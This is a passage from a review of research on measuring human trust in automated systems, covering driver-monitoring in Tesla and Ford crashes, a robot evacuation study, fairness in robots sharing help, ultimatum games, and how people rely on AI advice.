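Carmakers have used a similar measure on public roads. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it. To check this, the car measures the torque (turning force) that the driver's hands put on the wheel and gives a warning if it detects none for too long. Drivers who ignore the warnings can lose the use of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Tesla built this system to track attention, not trust. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, likewise describes it as a way of monitoring "driver engagement" in its summary of a closed investigation.

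In May 2016 a driver in Florida died when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that was crossing the highway. The Truth About Cars' *Tesla's Autopilot Alerted Driver to Retake Wheel Seven Times* (2017) reports that the car had detected hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds in the 37 minutes before the crash and had given seven warnings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, called touching the wheel "a poor surrogate for monitored driving engagement", according to Fortune (2017). It recommended that carmakers find other ways to monitor attention. The NTSB also found that the driver's use of Autopilot showed over-reliance and a poor understanding of its limits, according to Automotive Fleet.

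The board took the same view of steering-wheel torque after a fatal Tesla crash in 2018, reasoning that drivers can touch the wheel without looking at the road (The Drive, *NTSB Blames Smartphone Use, Tesla's 'Completely Inadequate' Tech*). A game had been active on the driver's phone. The board concluded that Tesla's ineffective monitoring had contributed to the crash (The Nation Thailand, *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*).

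Cameras that watch the driver's face measure attention more directly, but they also have problems. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two 2024 crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. In one, the driver kept looking away from the road, and each brief glance back reset the timer for the distraction alert. In the other, the camera could not distinguish watching the road from looking at a phone held in front of it.

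Such alerts also change the behaviour they measure. Once drivers learn that a touch or a glance stops the warning, they have a reason to respond that way even when they aren't paying attention, so a touch is mainly evidence that the driver wants the warning to stop.

Inferring trust from steering torque would add another uncertain step. Low torque can mean that a driver trusts the car, is playing a game or is resting a hand lightly on the wheel. The investigators reasonably described the drivers as over-reliant, because the term describes their behaviour, but that behaviour doesn't show what the drivers believed. A driver may know that the car makes mistakes and still look at a phone, as people do in cars with no automation.

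### Following a robot that had just got lost

The best-known mismatch between a machine's record and people's actions comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led volunteers, most of them college students, to a conference room. *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (Schneier, 2016) quotes the researchers' announcement that for some volunteers the robot first went into the wrong room and circled it twice. In the conference room, the volunteers filled in a survey about robots and read an article. While they were there, the researchers set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. The volunteers could follow the robot's directions or leave the way they had come in.

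All 26 people in the main analysis followed the robot, although half of them had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. Ubergizmo (2016), a technology news site, reports that the experiment began with 30 people. The researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and another two stayed in the room. If those two count as not following, 26 of 28 people followed, or 93 percent. Only 13 people saw the failure, so although all of them followed, the true rate for that group could be as low as about 75 percent.

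The researchers called this overtrust. Alan Wagner, one of the team, says in the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016) that people seem to think such robots know more about the world than they really do and never make mistakes. This explanation is plausible, especially for a robot whose label suggests it was designed for fires. A person might also reason that a robot can be bad at finding a conference room and still know where the exits are.

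Everyone in the analysis followed the robot, whether or not they had seen it fail, so their following doesn't show whether the failure lowered trust. Those who saw it fail may have trusted it less and followed anyway. There are at least three possible reasons for this.

The volunteers may have followed the robot out of obedience. They had agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers had already asked them to follow this robot once, so they may have thought the researchers wanted them to follow it again. Time pressure is another possible explanation. In a smoky building with an alarm sounding, people have little time to review a robot's record, and a clear direction is easy to act on. The volunteers may also have believed that a university would not put them in danger. In that case they had little to lose by following the robot, and under Lee and See's definition, a decision without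 risk involves little trust.

Some evidence counts against each of these as a full explanation. In earlier simulations by the same group, with over 1,000 people in total, most participants stopped following a guide robot after a single mistake. Those participants knew they were in no danger, so a feeling of safety alone doesn't explain why people in the building kept following. In extra trials, Space Daily reports, people began to question the robot when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, so they were not simply obeying it. Even then, some headed for a dark room blocked by furniture. They may have trusted the robot far too much, or they may have thought the fire was staged and so had little fear of a dark room.

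Further experiments could separate the explanations. Researchers could replace the robot with a cardboard arrow. If as many people followed the arrow, their choice would not depend on thinking the robot was clever. Researchers could also tell volunteers that they may leave any room by any route, which would weaken the pressure to obey. And they could stop people at the door and ask how likely it was that the robot was leading them to an exit. Someone who followed the robot but answered "30 percent" would not be overtrusting it.

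### How closely ratings and use agree across studies

Single experiments like these could be unusual, so it helps to look at many together. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they used automation or agreed with it. The average was 0.15, which means that differences in trust accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in use. (Patton describes this as a weighted average, but it matches the plain average of the listed figures. Weighting them by the number of participants gives between 0.16 and 0.17.)

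The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from one of Muir and Moray's pasteuriser experiments, which had six people, too few for 0.71 to be statistically significant. Three slightly negative correlations came from Lee and Moray's early work, with 18 people. Negative correlations are less surprising if operators decide whether to use a machine by comparing their trust in it with their self-confidence, since those who trust the machine most may trust themselves even more.

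*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a later published review, also found a low average correlation between trust and use. In the studies it reviewed, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use when experimenters made automation more reliable. Use is therefore less sensitive than trust ratings to improvements in reliability, which fits the pilots' similar use of the 70 and 90 percent aids.

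An average correlation of 0.15 probably understates the link between trust and use, because noisy measurements lower correlations. If random error accounts for 30 percent of the variation in a one-question trust rating and half of the variation in a short record of use, a true correlation of 0.25 will be measured as about 0.15. The average also combines responses to alarms with responses to silence, and one trust score is unlikely to predict both.

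The correlations also compare different people, while a designer may want to follow one person over time. Suppose Ana's trust falls from 8 to 6 after a fault, and she cuts her use of the automation from 40 to 20 percent. Ben's trust falls from 5 to 3, and he cuts his use from 90 to 70 percent. Each person's use falls with their trust, but Ben uses the automation more than Ana both before and after the fault, despite reporting less trust. This is how Ebinger and colleagues could find that ratings and behaviour change together even though ratings poorly predict who will use a system most. A behavioural proxy may therefore work for tracking changes if researchers first record each person's usual behaviour.

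Difficult tasks can push trust and use in opposite directions. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that a harder task makes people more likely to rely on automation, but the automation also makes more errors, which can lower their trust. If trust falls while use rises, researchers who infer trust from use would wrongly conclude that trust had risen.

How much people watch an automated system may be a better proxy for their trust than how much they use it. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, and suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure available. But that average comes from only three correlations in 41 people, two of them from the same 35 drivers. A third study, in which people clicked to see extra information instead of glancing at it, found a correlation of +0.35, and including it weakens the average to −0.14. Walker,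 Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, describe the relationship in the study of 35 drivers as strong, although Patton lists its correlations as only −0.25 and −0.27.

### Whether to believe actions or ratings

People who favour behavioural measures have a good practical case. A computer can record actions continuously without interrupting the task, and actions directly affect safety. A driver who watches a film at the wheel is in the same danger whether they rate their trust in the car at 3 out of 7 or at 7, so a safety engineer who had to choose between knowing the driver's behaviour and knowing the rating would choose the behaviour.

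The argument for asking people to rate their trust is that they can take the same action in very different states of mind. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) uses questionnaires because a measure of reliance "may just measure reliance". Patton gives the example of two overloaded operators who both depend on the same automation. One trusts it and can concentrate on other work. The other doesn't trust it but has to use it, so they feel more stress, keep checking it and do worse at their other work. Usage logs would show the same amount of use for both.

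Walker and colleagues recommend measuring trust, the intention to rely on a system and actual reliance separately. This is better than treating one as the true measure and the others as errors. If a designer only wants to predict who will switch on an aid, past use and workload may be enough, and there is no need to call the prediction a measure of trust. But a designer who wants to change what people do needs to know why they do it. Better training might help a pilot who wrongly thinks the communications aid is unreliable, but it would not help one who trusts the aid and prefers to answer the radio.

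To tell these two pilots apart, researchers would have to ask about each aid separately, soon after the pilot chose whether to use it. They would also need to record the workload and stakes at that moment, and vary the aid's accuracy enough for pilots to notice. Comparing 50 percent accuracy with 95 percent would be a much stronger test than comparing 70 with 90. The experiment would also need about 350 people to detect a correlation of 0.15 four times out of five, roughly twenty times as many as the Army laboratory tested.

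## Robots that share out help unequally: trust and perceived fairness

A robot that serves several people, unlike the pilots' aids and the drivers' cars, has to divide its help, and each person can judge whether it does so fairly. Perceived fairness is a person's judgement that a system's decisions, or the shares it gives out, are just, regardless of how the person then acts. It may affect people's trust in a robot's ethics (moral trust) as well as in its ability (performance trust).

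In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024) had 40 people play the video game Space Invaders against a robot called Shutter. Each player shot alien ships on one side of the screen. A second robot, a humanoid called Nao, could shoot aliens on either side, and its hits counted towards that side's score. The robots' ships fired slightly faster than the human's, so Nao's help was a large advantage. Participants earned a dollar for every game in which they beat Shutter.

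Each participant played three two-minute games. In the first, Nao switched sides after every ten aliens. In each of the other two, it helped only one player for a minute and divided its help equally for the other minute, so the favoured player got about three quarters of its time. The one-sided minute came early in one game and late in the other, and about half the participants played the early version first. Nao favoured the participant in 20 cases and Shutter in the other 20.

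### Ratings during and after the game

After each game, participants watched a recording that stopped at 5, 60 and 119 seconds. At each stop they rated how much they agreed that Nao's support towards them had been fair up to that point, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then rated the whole game.

| One-sided minute | At 5 seconds | At 60 seconds | At 119 seconds | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 | 1.60 |
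| Late | 2.82 | 3.28 | 1.82 | 1.63 |

When the robot gave equal help, ratings during the game averaged 3.35 and did not change significantly, and the rating for the whole game was 3.48. Tiredness probably explains little of the drop in later scores, even though the equal game always came first, because the rating was still 3.28 after a minute of equal help in the late version.

The timing of the unfairness affected the ratings during the game but not the final judgement. Claure and colleagues had expected late unfairness to affect it more, because people remember recent events best. They suggest that watching the recording first may have removed this effect.

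The whole-game ratings are also lower than any rating given during the same game. People seem to have judged each game by its worst minute rather than its average. Averaging the three ratings would give about 2.3 and 2.6, which would overestimate how fair people thought the games were.

Fairness ratings during the games did not differ significantly between the people Nao favoured and the others (p = 0.31). Whole-game ratings averaged 2.45 for the favoured group and 1.96 for the others (p = 0.07), but 20 people per group were too few to show whether this gap was real. The favoured group still thought the help was unfair. Their average rating for the unequal games could have been at most about 2.3, below the midpoint of 3, even if everyone in the other group had given the lowest possible rating. They also felt closer to Nao than the other group did, so a person can feel close to a robot whose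 behaviour they consider unfair.

Claure and colleagues also tested a theory from organisational psychology that people call an event unfair when it leaves someone worse off, when whoever caused it could have acted differently, and when the act broke a moral norm. The 20 people who saw Shutter favoured rated all three conditions at each stop. The table shows how well each condition identified the moments these people rated as unfair. F1 combines the share of unfair moments a condition identifies with the share of its identifications that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

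| Condition | Correlation with unfairness | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nao reduced my chances of success | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Nao could have acted differently | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Nao's decisions were socially inappropriate | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| All three together | | 0.78 |

Requiring all three conditions identified 65 percent of the unfair moments, while reduced chances alone identified 91 percent. Most people thought throughout that Nao could have acted differently, so that condition barely distinguished fair moments from unfair ones. The correlation of 0.80 may be high because "inappropriate" and "unfair" are nearly the same judgement. A robot could estimate reduced chances from its own log, but it would miss the people who gained and still thought the game unfair.

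### Moral trust and performance trust

After each game, participants filled in a questionnaire that scores the two kinds of trust separately. Moral trust averaged 4.21 with equal help, 2.55 with early unfairness and 2.64 with late unfairness. Performance trust was also higher with equal help than in the unequal games. It averaged 5.00 among people who gained from the unequal help and 4.38 among those who saw Shutter gain, but moral trust showed no such effect. (The paper prints the same test result for this gap as for the difference between games, which must be a slip. The standard errors suggest a p-value near 0.01, or higher if they treat each person's three ratings as independent.)

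People who got less help from Nao had good reason to trust it less. Trust in Lee and See's sense concerns the truster's own goals, and a robot that shoots well for your opponent doesn't serve your goals. Claure and colleagues instead call the gap in performance trust a self-serving bias, since both groups were rating the same robot.

Participants could mark any item as "does not apply", and did so for 41.4 percent of moral items but only 5.2 percent of performance items. Many people apparently don't think a robot can be sincere or ethical, and some sociologists similarly argue that a robot cannot betray anyone. People who gained marked 50.4 percent of the moral items as not applicable, compared with 32.5 percent for those who lost out. People may be more willing to judge a robot morally when it treats them badly, or those who gained may have preferred not to condemn a robot that was earning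 them money.

These missing answers make a single trust score hard to interpret. Suppose Ana gives Nao 5 for performance and marks every moral item as not applicable, while Ben gives it 5 for performance and 2 for morality. If the score averages only the answers given, Ana's trust is 5 and Ben's is 3.5. If it counts missing answers as zero, Ana's falls to 2.5 and she seems to trust Nao less than Ben does. A reader could not tell from either score that Ana thought the moral items did not apply. The moral trust averages have a related weakness, because they include only people who thought the items applied.

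A single question such as "how much do you trust this robot?" doesn't separate trust in the robot's ability from moral trust, so each person decides which kind to report. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, reviewed 33 experiments with robots and found that researchers often confused the two and had few objective measures of moral trust, which the review calls relation-based trust. A robot might earn one kind without the other. For example, people may trust a machine with a critical factory job but not as a companion in a nursing home, or trust a companion robot but not let it sort a resident's pills.

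Law and Scheutz's review also reports a behavioural proxy as a finding about trust. They write that people trusted the table-clearing robot more when it planned around their trust, but they infer this from people intervening less, and people's trust ratings were not significantly higher. In any case, letting a robot pick up a wine glass is evidence of performance trust at most, since a person can doubt a robot's ethics and still expect it not to drop the glass.

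### A minimum share for the weaker player

A robot that always helps the most skilled person may get more done but lose everyone else's trust. Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, tested whether guaranteeing each person a minimum share would help maintain trust. They paired 282 people online to play Tetris, a game of fitting falling blocks together, for a joint score. In each of a game's 30 turns, an algorithm chose which player controlled the next seven blocks.

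A multi-armed bandit problem is named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull earns something and also gives information about that machine. Here the players take the place of the machines, and the algorithm gives a free turn to whoever has the higher value of

average score + 2 × √(ln T ÷ n)

T is the number of turns in the game, and n is the number the player has had. The second term is larger for a player who has had few turns, so the algorithm keeps checking whether that player is better than they seemed.

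The fairness constraint reserves some turns for each player. With a 25 percent minimum, each block of four turns includes one for each player and two that can go to either. With a 33 percent minimum, each block of three includes one for each player and one that can go to either. With a 50 percent minimum, the players alternate.

Weaker players, meaning those who did worse than their partners, trusted the system more with the 33 percent minimum than with 25 percent (p = 0.037). The difference between 50 and 25 percent was not significant (p = 0.061). The overall test was also close to the usual threshold. (The paper gives its p-value as 0.025, but the reported F of 3.172 implies 0.045.)

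Weaker players' fairness ratings did not differ significantly between the three minimum shares of turns, so the experiment doesn't show that unfairness caused the loss of trust. When the minimum was 25 percent, weaker players may have disliked waiting longer for a turn. They rated their own share as less fair than stronger players rated theirs (3.97 against 4.82 on a seven-point scale), but 3.97 is almost exactly neutral. Some people thought the better player deserved more turns. One wrote that this "makes sense but was why it felt unfair".

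The shares were also less unequal than the minimums suggest, because the formula pulls them back towards equality unless one player is far better. The algorithm scaled scores so that 300 points a turn counted as 1. If the weaker player has had 12 turns and the stronger one 18, the second terms of the formula are 1.06 and 0.87, so the stronger player gets the next free turn only if they lead by about 59 points a turn. If the split is 5 turns to 15, the required lead is about 209 points a turn. In pilot games, a 25 percent minimum and no minimum produced similar shares.

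People may not see small inequalities as unfair. In *Beyond Attention*, Arlinghaus, Ashok and colleagues (2025) had a robot lead group interviews with 35 people. Participants who got less of its attention felt more excluded, but only after the inequality passed a threshold. If the same holds for turns in a game, many of the Tetris teams may never have reached that threshold.

Team scores did not differ significantly between the three minimums, although the median was higher when shares were more equal. With the 25 percent minimum, weaker players scored less per turn, and Claure and colleagues suggest that they may have stopped trying. The algorithm could produce the same pattern even if they kept trying, because a player who starts badly by chance gets fewer turns and so fewer chances to raise their average.

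### Overriding a system that seems unfair

In both the Space Invaders and the Tetris experiments, people had to accept the machine's decisions, so the results can't show whether those who trusted it less would have relied on it less. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) let people choose whether to follow an AI's recommendations. The 600 participants each read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person described was a professor or a teacher, with a bonus of 5 pence for each correct answer. The AI recommended the right answer for eight of the biographies and the wrong one for six. All six errors followed gender stereotypes, as the AI labelled women professors as teachers and men teachers as professors.

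One group saw only the recommendations. A second also saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlighted words related to gender, such as "husband". The highlights showed which words two different AI models had used, but both models gave the same recommendations. People rated the procedure's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 when they saw job-related words and 2.54 when they saw gendered ones.

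People who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52 percent of the recommendations, while those who gave the highest overrode 31 percent. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas, reports that people overrode 4.5 percentage points more recommendations when they saw gendered words. This fits well with the first result, since a fall of 21 points over the four steps of the rating scale suggests that a one-point difference in perceived fairness should change overrides by about 5 points. Because the researchers assigned the explanations at random, the 4.5-point difference is better evidence of an effect on behaviour than the correlation alone.

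Perceived fairness still may not be why people overrode the AI. An AI that identifies a teacher by the word "husband" looks incompetent as well as biased, so people may have overridden it because they lost performance trust. The researchers didn't measure trust, which they distinguish from reliance. They also asked about fairness after the task, when people who had often overridden the AI might have called it unfair to be consistent with their earlier choices.

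A single override is weak evidence of how fair a person thinks the AI is. If an observer starts out knowing that the person is equally likely to hold the lowest or the highest opinion of its fairness, one override raises the chance of the lowest opinion from 50 to 63 percent, and one acceptance instead lowers it to 41 percent. People who thought the system completely fair still rejected nearly a third of its recommendations, presumably because they thought those recommendations were wrong.

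The extra overrides were no more accurate. People who gave low fairness ratings corrected more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers. Average accuracy was between 57 and 59 percent in all three groups, compared with 57 percent for accepting every recommendation.

The overrides changed who suffered from the errors. Without explanations, people wrongly labelled women professors as teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than men professors. The gap shrank to 9.7 points when the explanations showed gendered words and widened when they showed job-related ones. The job-related explanations made the AI seem fairer but led to less equal results, so a designer who used fairness ratings to check for bias would have chosen the version with the larger gap.

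### Accepting an unfair offer from a computer

Economists study reactions to unfairness with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Rejecting a low offer therefore costs the responder money, which makes it a stronger sign of disapproval than a rating.

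In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey and colleagues (2003) scanned the brains of 19 people as they responded to proposed splits of 10 dollars. Each participant saw the same offers from supposed human partners and from a computer. Participants rejected offers of 1 and 2 dollars significantly less often when the computer made them. Unfair offers from humans also produced more activity in the insula, a brain region associated with anger and disgust, than unfair offers from the computer.

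People may accept a computer's low offer because they think it is less unfair, or because they think it is equally unfair but see no point in refusing. *How social cognition can inform social decision making* suggests that people expect a human to make better offers after a rejection, while a computer may repeat the same offer whatever they do. Rejection can also punish a person by denying them the money, but a computer has no use for it.

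In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) separated accepting an offer from being content with it. All the players were human. Proposers chose between an equal split and one that gave them 80 percent. Half the games used ultimatum rules. In the other half, a responder who refused lost their own share but the proposer kept theirs. Only the responders knew which rules applied, so unfair offers were about equally common under both.

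Responders rejected 33.3 percent of unfair offers under the ultimatum rules but only 6.5 percent when rejection couldn't affect the proposer. Yet they reported more anger in the second case, averaging 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4. An observer who took acceptance as a sign of satisfaction would have wrongly concluded that responders were more satisfied in the second case.

A simple model of inequity aversion, the dislike of unequal outcomes, shows how this can happen. For a responder who gets less than the proposer,

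value of an outcome = own money − k × (proposer's money − own money)

where k is how much the responder dislikes being worse off. Take an offer of 2 dollars out of 10 and a k of 0.5.

| Situation | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal leaves both with nothing | 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 | 0 | Refuse |
| Refusal costs only the responder | 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 | 0 − 0.5 × 8 = −4 | Accept |
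| The proposer is a computer, so nobody else gains | 2 | 0 | Accept |

The responder dislikes inequality equally in all three cases. Only the consequences of refusing have changed, or who receives the rest of the money.

People do not always respond differently to human and computer offers. In *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, where a third player received a share but had no say, people accepted 53 percent of the computer's offers and 52 percent of the human ones. In this version of the game, a computer's unfair offer could hurt a human bystander, which may have given people more reason to reject it.

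People also don't seem to hold a machine to a lower standard when it acts for someone. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked people how appropriate it was to reject a low offer, and they judged it equally appropriate whether the offer came from a person or from a language model acting on a person's behalf. Unlike in the brain-scanning experiment, a rejection here would leave the person behind the model worse off.

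### Using a system one thinks unfair

The table shows what people did and what they reported in these experiments. Schoeffer and colleagues come closest to linking perceived fairness to reliance on a machine, but none of the experiments measured both trust in a machine and reliance on it.

| Experiment | Behaviour | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Claure and colleagues, Space Invaders | No measure of reliance | Fairness, both kinds of trust, closeness |
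| Claure and colleagues, Tetris | Game scores, but not reliance | Fairness and trust |
| Schoeffer and colleagues | Accepting or overriding | Fairness |
| Sanfey and colleagues | Accepting or rejecting | Brain activity instead |
| Buskens and colleagues | Accepting or rejecting | Emotions |
| *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* | None | Appropriateness |

Suppose a hospital robot brings supplies to two wards but favours one, and its log shows two nurses and a doctor as regular users. The nurse on the favoured ward may think this unfair but use the robot because it saves her time. The nurse on the other ward may use it because nobody else delivers supplies. The doctor, who never waits for a delivery, may call the robot unfair but still use it because the unfairness doesn't affect him.

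*Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* reports an experiment with human partners that measured both acceptance and perceived fairness. Of 35 men, 11 accepted a split that gave them nothing, although the group's average fairness rating for it was only 16 out of 100. At least three of the 11 rated it at zero. Rejecting the split would also have left them with nothing, so accepting it cost them no money. Two other men rated the split as perfectly fair, explaining that the money belonged to the other person.

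People can also reject a system they think is fair. A nurse may believe that the robot treats both wards equally but still send it back because it brought the wrong drug. If the hospital treated her refusal as a complaint about fairness, it would change the delivery schedule instead of fixing how the robot selects drugs.

Behaviour is more informative when it goes against the person's own interest. If Space Invaders players could pay to switch Nao off, those losing because it helped Shutter would have a financial reason to do so, whatever they thought of its fairness. A player Nao was helping would lose both the fee and a likely bonus by switching it off, so doing so would be fairly strong evidence that the player objected to the unequal help, although a player who wanted to win unaided might do the same.

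## AI advice and coding agents: reading trust from choices and usage logs

As with other systems, people can agree with an AI by coincidence. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, compared two ways of recording people's decisions. Their 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office. Each read data on 15 students and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out, with help from an AI that was right about 11 of them. About half the participants saw the AI's prediction straight away. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the prediction and gave a final answer.

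Participants' final answers matched the AI's 73 percent of the time. But when people in the two-step group began by disagreeing with the AI, they switched to its answer only 35 percent of the time. The two figures fit together if first answers already matched the AI's in about 59 percent of cases:

0.59 + 0.41 × 0.35 = 0.73

Roughly four fifths of the agreement therefore involved no change of mind. This figure is approximate because the 73 percent covers both groups. However, first answers were right 67 percent of the time and the AI was right 73 percent of the time, so coincidence alone would produce agreement in 58 percent of cases.

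The difference matters when comparing people. One person's initial answer might match the AI's in 12 of the 15 cases, and they might never switch in the other three. Another person's might match in six cases, and they might switch to the AI's answer in six of the other nine. Both end up agreeing with the AI 80 percent of the time, but only the second person ever changed their answer to match the AI's.

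Scores on a trust questionnaire correlated only weakly with agreement and switching, at 0.25 for each, so stated trust accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in either measure. The correlation is a little higher than the average of 0.15 that Patton found for older kinds of automation. Noise probably lowers the figure for switching, because the average participant disagreed with the AI in only about six cases, and a single switch changes that person's rate by 17 percentage points. Participants also had no stake in the outcome, since their decisions affected no real students and their pay was fixed.

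The questionnaire came after all 15 decisions, so people's choices could have shaped their answers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a better order for testing whether trust affects reliance. People rate their trust after each problem, and researchers compare that rating with whether the person switches to the AI's answer on the next problem.

Asking people for a first answer may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high in the two-step group, which answered before seeing the prediction, as in the one-step group. If half of the one-step group accepted a mistake, about 61 percent of the two-step group would. Earlier experiments found instead that committing to an answer makes people less willing to follow an AI. All the wrong predictions in Spillner and colleagues' experiment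 came from the same four student cases, so other cases might give a different result.

Switching is also a weaker sign of trust when the AI gives reasons, because people can find an argument convincing without trusting whoever made it. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an assistant argued that a budget was too high, and the researchers counted people as following its advice if they switched from approving the budget to rejecting it. This measure does work for questions with no correct answer.

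### How often people follow advice and how well they choose

Researchers usually call reliance on an AI appropriate when people accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition treats two different problems as one. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. (This is not the Guo who developed the Beta model of trust.)

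The framework treats the person as choosing between their own first answer and the AI's. Their reliance level is the share of disagreements in which they choose the AI's answer. It has no value when the two answers are the same, because the choice then makes no difference. Guo and colleagues compare the person's score with three others:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The better of always following the AI and never following it |
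| Benchmark | The best expected score from choosing case by case with the information available |
| Benchmark at the same reliance level | The best expected score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person does |

Two kinds of loss follow from these:

reliance loss = (benchmark − benchmark at the same reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (benchmark at the same reliance level − person's score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

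In an invented example, Mia and Leo each disagree with an AI on 100 yes-or-no questions, and each correct final answer earns a point. The AI is right on 75 percent of the 60 routine questions but only 25 percent of the 40 unusual ones. Always following the AI earns 45 + 10 = 55 points and never following it earns 45, so the baseline is the higher score, 55. The benchmark is 45 + 30 = 75 points, earned by following the AI on the routine questions and ignoring it on the unusual ones.

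| | Mia | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI on routine questions | 40 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Follows the AI on unusual questions | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Reliance level | 60% | 80% |
| Score | 55 | 65 |
| Benchmark at the same reliance level | 75 | 65 |
| Reliance loss | 0% | 50% |
| Discrimination loss | 100% | 0% |

Mia follows the AI exactly as often as an ideal decision-maker would, but scores no higher than someone who always follows it. Leo follows it too often and still scores higher than Mia. A designer who saw only Mia's score and tried to change how much she trusted the AI would move her reliance away from the ideal level. She needs help recognising the unusual questions.

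Even an ideal decision-maker would commit both kinds of error under the usual definition. Such a person would follow the AI on all the routine questions, accepting 15 wrong answers, and ignore it on the unusual ones, rejecting 10 correct answers. These outcomes are bad luck, since nobody with the same information could have avoided them.

Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than people that always following it was nearly the best strategy, which left little chance of showing that people and AI do better together. In another, people answered questions from a law school admission test. They followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

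The third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. People who gave their own answer first had a reliance level closer to the ideal, though they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI. Spillner and colleagues found more overreliance with the same procedure, but they counted every acceptance of a wrong answer as overreliance, so their measure can't show whether people followed the AI too often or in the wrong cases.

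The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as reviews and exam questions are. If researchers calculate it directly from the results, the ideal decision-maker in effect knows who was right each time. In the example, that would raise the benchmark from 75 to 100, and someone who had made the best possible choices would seem to have missed 25 points. Guo and colleagues used this high estimate for their main results, but they reached the same conclusions with a lower one that groups similar cases.

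A reliance level is a better behavioural proxy for trust than simple agreement, but it also depends on other factors, such as self-confidence. Someone who doubts their own first answer will choose the AI's more often, just as juice plant operators with low self-confidence left the pumps on automatic.

### Wording, warmth and checking

The way an AI phrases its advice can also change what people do. In *You Complete Me*, Zhang, Lee and Carter (2022) asked people online to identify objects with an AI assistant whose skills either overlapped with theirs or complemented them. In the first study, participants relied on the assistant more when it was good at what they were bad at, but their trust did not always follow the same pattern. In a second study, the assistant explained its guesses. Zhang's summary of the project, *Human-AI Teams and Complementary Expertise*, reports that "embracing" language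 made people agree with the assistant more and "distancing" language made them agree less. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 papers, describes the finding differently, saying that assertive wording raised reliance but not trust.

This can be rational. If a colleague calls one answer certain and another a guess, it makes sense to follow the first and check the second, without changing one's opinion of the colleague. Trust ratings usually concern the adviser as a whole, while wording can indicate how reliable a single answer is. Relying on wording becomes a problem if the AI sounds just as certain when it is wrong.

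The effect may also depend on the task. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports an experiment in which 136 people identified bird species with explanations that varied in assertiveness. According to Wang and colleagues, assertiveness had no direct effect on reliance in that experiment.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people who could use both a chatbot and web search to find information. A warm style made them more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. Whether they checked its answers depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, including how much they trusted them, and little on the answers themselves. This fits Patton's suggestion that monitoring may be a better proxy for trust than use. But some people checked whatever the context, so not checking is probably stronger evidence of trust in someone who usually checks than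 in someone who never does.

### A trust game with a chatbot

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, December 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. The second tested whether people trust a chatbot more when it is more humanlike. Its 2,400 participants, 400 each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, chatted with one of four versions of GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. One version had a human name and icon, wrote informally and varied its response speed. Another was warm and asked friendly questions. The third did all of these things, and the fourth did none of them.

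Participants then said how much they trusted the system, whether they trusted its information to be correct, and whether they would trust it more than other people. They also played a trust game, in which they could send the chatbot up to 100 points, worth real money, and it decided how many to return.

Across all six countries, people rated the most humanlike version as more humanlike, but neither the questions nor the game showed a significant increase in trust. People sent almost the same number of points to the most and least humanlike versions (p = 0.97). With about 600 people per version, the researchers could rule out all but small differences in the game.

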